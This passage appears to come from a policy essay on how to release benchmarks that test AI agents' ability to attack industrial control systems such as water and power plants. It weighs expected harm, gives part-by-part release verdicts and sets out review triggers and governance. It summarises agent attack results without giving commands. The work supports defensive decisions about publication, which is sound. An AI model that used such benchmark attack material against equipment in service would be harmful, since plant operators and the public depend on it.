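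A team therefore cannot decide using the formula alone, but can use it to see what it has to argue. Someone who wants to publish functions for operating circuit breakers should explain which obstacle the functions remove, how many other obstacles remain and why the rise is probably small. GovAI's finding that coordination limits the largest grid attacks supports a small estimate, though less strongly at $10 billion.

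A yearly figure can also mislead, because gating only delays some attackers. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, they wait 1.05 years on average. Publishing the material gives them about a year's head start, which adds roughly $1 million in expected harm in the grid example and none after that. An opportunist who would never have found a substitute keeps the advantage until plants replace the equipment. At $900,000 a year, that adds up to $18 million in expected harm over 20 years.

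Teams can also overstate the benefit of openness. USC ISI's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* describes researchers' attempts to find and use the code and data behind published papers. They ran into broken links, missing components, thin documentation and outdated software. A public benchmark that nobody can run helps few people, so a team that relies on the $200,000 should also plan to maintain its files.

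The researchers who benefit from open release are rarely the people who would lose water or electricity in an attack. This is a good reason to gate a benchmark when the benefits and harms of open release are about equal.

### Verdicts on four suites

The table shows how the test applies to CritBench, PLCBench, a private government range and a hypothetical suite that attacks unpatched controllers still in service. The government range is assumed to use a simulated plant, like the one in AISI's Cooling Tower, and to contain no classified information or data from a real utility.

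| Suite | Part | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritBench | Task texts, scoring code, simulated devices | Open | Little use against real equipment |
| CritBench | Expected answers | Withheld while the test is in use | Protects scores |
| CritBench | Configuration files and traffic recordings | Open if they come from a laboratory and the owner agrees; otherwise altered copies | Contracts and real layouts |
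| CritBench | Functions that read from devices | Open | Public libraries do much the same |
| CritBench | Functions that change settings | Gated at first release; too late to restrict now | Could help people with weaker models |
| PLCBench | Process models, prompts, scoring code, outcomes | Open | Little use outside the laboratory |
| PLCBench | Memory locations | Gated, then open once the layout changes | Protects scores |
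| PLCBench | Software-only version | Open | Only four simulated processes |
| PLCBench | Edited timelines | Open, without the connection steps | Serves most readers |
| PLCBench | Complete trajectories | Gated | Connection steps may work elsewhere |
| PLCBench | Attack scripts | Withheld, after an outside check | Few researchers need them |
| Government range | Results, run counts, defences, limitations | Open | Readers need them to interpret the scores |
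| Government range | The range and its tools | Gated: the institute runs submitted models | Could serve for practice or training |
| Government range | Trajectories | Withheld, with extracts for those who can act on them | May contain new attack methods |
| Unpatched controllers | Warning and protective advice | Open on the agreed date | Operators need it |
| Unpatched controllers | Results, code that reads the laboratory's state | Open | Little use in an attack |
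| Unpatched controllers | Detailed task texts | Gated | Could serve as a plan |
| Unpatched controllers | Working attacks and trajectories | Withheld | They work on equipment in service |
| Unpatched controllers | The controller's built-in software | Withheld unless the manufacturer agrees | Licence |

In CritBench, the choice between open and gated release is close only for the functions that change settings. Gating them could hold back someone with a middling model and no industrial experience, though not someone with a strong model, which could write similar code. Gating them for about a year would therefore have been reasonable when Keppler and colleagues first posted the code. Removing the code now would mainly inconvenience honest users, since anyone could already have a copy.

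The next version of the benchmark should get a new release decision. Keppler and colleagues plan to move some tasks onto real hardware so that the test captures how particular manufacturers' devices behave. Functions that the team has adjusted to work on commercial relays would be more likely to work on equipment in service than functions written for an emulation.

For PLCBench, the verdicts mostly match the plans of Zhou and colleagues, with two differences. Their edited timelines should leave out how an agent connected to the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, where most agents failed. The team also intends to publish the memory locations, but it could show them only to an auditor until it has moved the values elsewhere.

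A small trial suggests that moving the values would work, since agents could still complete the four-tank task. When Zhou and colleagues scattered the values across the software controller's memory, agents changed a process-linked value in all 14 attempts and reached the full target in three. With the usual layout, they reached it in five of 15 attempts. The trial was too small to show whether the new layout made the task harder.

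The release decision for the software-only version would change if the team added a generator that could produce thousands of different simulated plants. Access to the generator should be gated until someone has tested how much a model learns from it.

Gating suits a government range better than a university benchmark. An institute such as AISI already has the staff and computers to run other people's models, so outsiders lose less when it keeps the files. But the institute has to accept downloadable models and models from small or foreign developers. If it tests only the largest companies' models, gating will have most of the drawbacks of secrecy. The institute should also give an equipment manufacturer any part of a trajectory that reveals a flaw in its products.

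The hardest case is the hypothetical suite of ten tasks that a security company builds around a controller used by several thousand water plants. The controller is insecure by design, and the manufacturer will not have a replacement for two years. If 20 groups a year attack such plants and a working attack raises each group's chance of success by one percentage point, publication causes $1.8 million a year in expected harm (the last row of the earlier table), which is more than most benchmarks are worth to outside researchers.

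The company could warn the water plants privately and publish the attacks a year later. Under Commey's assumptions, the head start helps a plant only if it installs protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If plants install protection at a rate of μ a year and the release comes after T years, the chance of this is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

If protection takes two years on average (μ = 0.5), with λ = 0.95 and T = 1 year, the chance is about 26%. If the plants instead use a temporary firewall that takes two months on average (μ = 6), the chance rises to about 86%. The company should therefore spend the year helping plants install firewalls, and publish the attacks only when it has evidence that most plants have done so, even if the planned date has passed.

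In the meantime it can publish its results and a description of the general weakness, without the commands.

### When to reconsider

A team should write down the reasons for its release decision on the day it decides. Commey recommends a release memorandum that names the period it covers, the groups it affects, each group's access with and without release, and the evidence behind the estimates. The memorandum should also state what would lead the team to reopen the decision.

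| Trigger | Example of a threshold | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Plants deploy a fix | A survey finds that 80% of affected plants have installed it | Consider publishing the attack |
| Downloadable models catch up | One solves half the private tasks using only public manuals | Loosen controls on solutions; recheck tools and training tasks |
| The test saturates | The five best models all score above 95% | Stop hiding answers to protect scores; review the hazard separately |
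| Material leaks | A private marker appears in a model's output | Retire the tasks and warn those at risk |
| Promised protection fails | The manufacturer misses its date or the patch does not work | Extend the restriction and publish defensive advice |

The percentages are suggestions. Each team should set its own before it sees any results, because a team that sets them afterward can always choose ones that justify changing nothing.

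As downloadable models improve, the case for withholding an attack or tool can weaken or strengthen. If such a model can already produce the withheld attack, keeping the attack secret achieves little. But the model might instead be just good enough to use a ready-made tool that earlier models could not handle, which makes the tool more dangerous. The team should rerun its tests with and without the tool before it relaxes any restrictions.

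These reviews have to be frequent. Commey cites AISI's estimate from July 2026 that leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. When a closed model solves a withheld task for the first time, the team should plan to review the task again within four months.

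Falling costs also matter, because an attacker who can afford many attempts has less need of a published solution. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus. The cheapest model may not offer the cheapest successful attack, however, because it may need more attempts to succeed.

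If nothing sets off a trigger, the team should review the decision once a year anyway.

### Who should decide

Authors have to make the first decision, because they know the material best and choose what to build before anyone else sees it. But they also have an interest in the outcome. An academic gains citations from an open benchmark, and a company may prefer to keep a test that makes its product look good. At least one person outside the team who understands industrial equipment should check the reasoning for any part that could work against equipment in use.

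Conference reviewers provide a further check. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* that all the top security conferences now have policies on artifacts, the code and data behind a paper. The policies vary in strictness. For 2027, IEEE S&P encourages but does not require authors to have their artifacts evaluated. The 2026 ACM CCS paper template has an open-science section and follows USENIX's ethics policy.

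USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) requires every submission to the 2027 USENIX Security Symposium to include an appendix that describes the artifacts and how to obtain them, or explains why the authors cannot provide them. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to share something publicly, but still asks authors to show the material to the reviewers in confidence if they can. Before USENIX gives a paper final acceptance, its authors must publish any submitted material that they can safely make public.

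For its 2026 symposium, USENIX told reviewers to judge authors' reasons for withholding material. If reviewers found a reason unconvincing, the authors had to share the material or lose their place in the symposium. The rules gave zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about) as an example of what authors might legitimately withhold. The rules also recommended storing sensitive files under restricted access and everything else in a separate public archive. Authors who restricted harmless files could have their acceptance withdrawn.

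These rules fit the part-by-part approach well, because one dangerous file does not excuse a team from publishing the rest. But they guard against too much secrecy far better than too much openness, since authors must explain why they withhold a file but not why they publish everything. USENIX has even made its ethics appendix optional for 2027, although reviewers may still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

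Reviewers can also reach their decision after a paper is already public. USENIX lets authors post a paper online while it is under review, and a paper submitted on 25 August 2026 received its decision on 3 December, 100 days later. Rejecting the paper then would not remove the copies of a file that people had been downloading since August.

Some paper checklists cover the risks of release. *KaliBench* (2026), a test of how well models use the security tools in the Kali Linux operating system, includes a checklist question about authors' safeguards for high-risk data and models. According to the checklist, effective safeguards are difficult, and authors need only make a "best faith effort". A security conference could add a narrower requirement that authors, before posting anything, write one paragraph on each part of their benchmark that could work against equipment in use. Some authors would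 treat this as a formality, but a reviewer could at least see which parts they had considered.

Manufacturers should be able to comment on a proposed release but not veto it. They know which other products share a weakness and roughly how many are in service, which a benchmark team can seldom find out alone. They also have a commercial reason to keep weaknesses private. The team should give them a fixed time to reply, correct any factual errors they identify, and then make the release decision itself.

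A standing board could handle the hardest cases more consistently than separate teams could. It would need industrial engineers, security researchers and plant operators from several countries. It would also need someone to manage gated access when it recommended that, which the biosecurity board in the H5N1 case lacked. It should review only large collections of training tasks and working attacks on unfixed equipment. If it also had to review every quiz about network protocols, the wait would soon be longer than the tests stay useful. No such board seems to exist, so for now a team could ask a government AI institute or a vulnerability coordinator to supply a reviewer.

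### Open by default or gated by default

Many decisions will rest on weak evidence, so it matters which option a team chooses when it is unsure.

The argument for open release is that much of a typical benchmark suite is harmless and that outsiders need access to the suite to find its mistakes. Nobody has shown that publishing an industrial benchmark helped a real attacker, but open tests of ordinary software have repeatedly let outsiders correct wrong scores. Open release by default also makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result.

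Supporters of gating can reply that the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because so few industrial suites have been public for long. The benefits seen with ordinary software also may not apply to equipment that stays in use for decades.

The main argument for gating is that a team can make a gated benchmark public later but cannot recall files it has already released. Suppose waiting a year to learn more costs researchers $200,000. If there is a 10% chance that the team will discover a danger with an expected harm of $5 million, waiting avoids $500,000 in harm on average and is the better choice. If the chance is 1%, waiting avoids only $50,000 on average, and publishing now is the better choice.

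Another reason for caution is that other people may build on the material. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* points out that researchers' tools become "primitives that other actors integrate", so an author cannot foresee what a scaffold will be part of in two years. The paper recommends that authors publish a safety review stating which actions the scaffold should refuse, which it cannot reliably refuse and how someone might modify it.

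One objection to gated release is that restrictions tend to stay in place. Lifting one takes work and earns little credit, so a restriction that was sensible for a year can last for ten through neglect. Small utilities and researchers in poorer countries wait longest for access, while a well-funded attacker finds another route. Commey's model gives this objection some support, because restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. The model does not show that open release is better, because the harm opportunists cause with it may outweigh what defenders lose under restriction.

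Teams should set a default for each part of a benchmark suite, since neither open nor gated release suits the whole. A team should publish a part by default unless the part could work against equipment in use and most plants lack a fix. Parts that meet both conditions should be gated by default, because the irreversibility of publication then outweighs the case for openness. Each gate should expire after a year unless the team renews it in writing with a reason. Authors who want to publish a gated attack would have to justify doing so during the first year, and after that the burden of proof would shift to those who want to keep it restricted.
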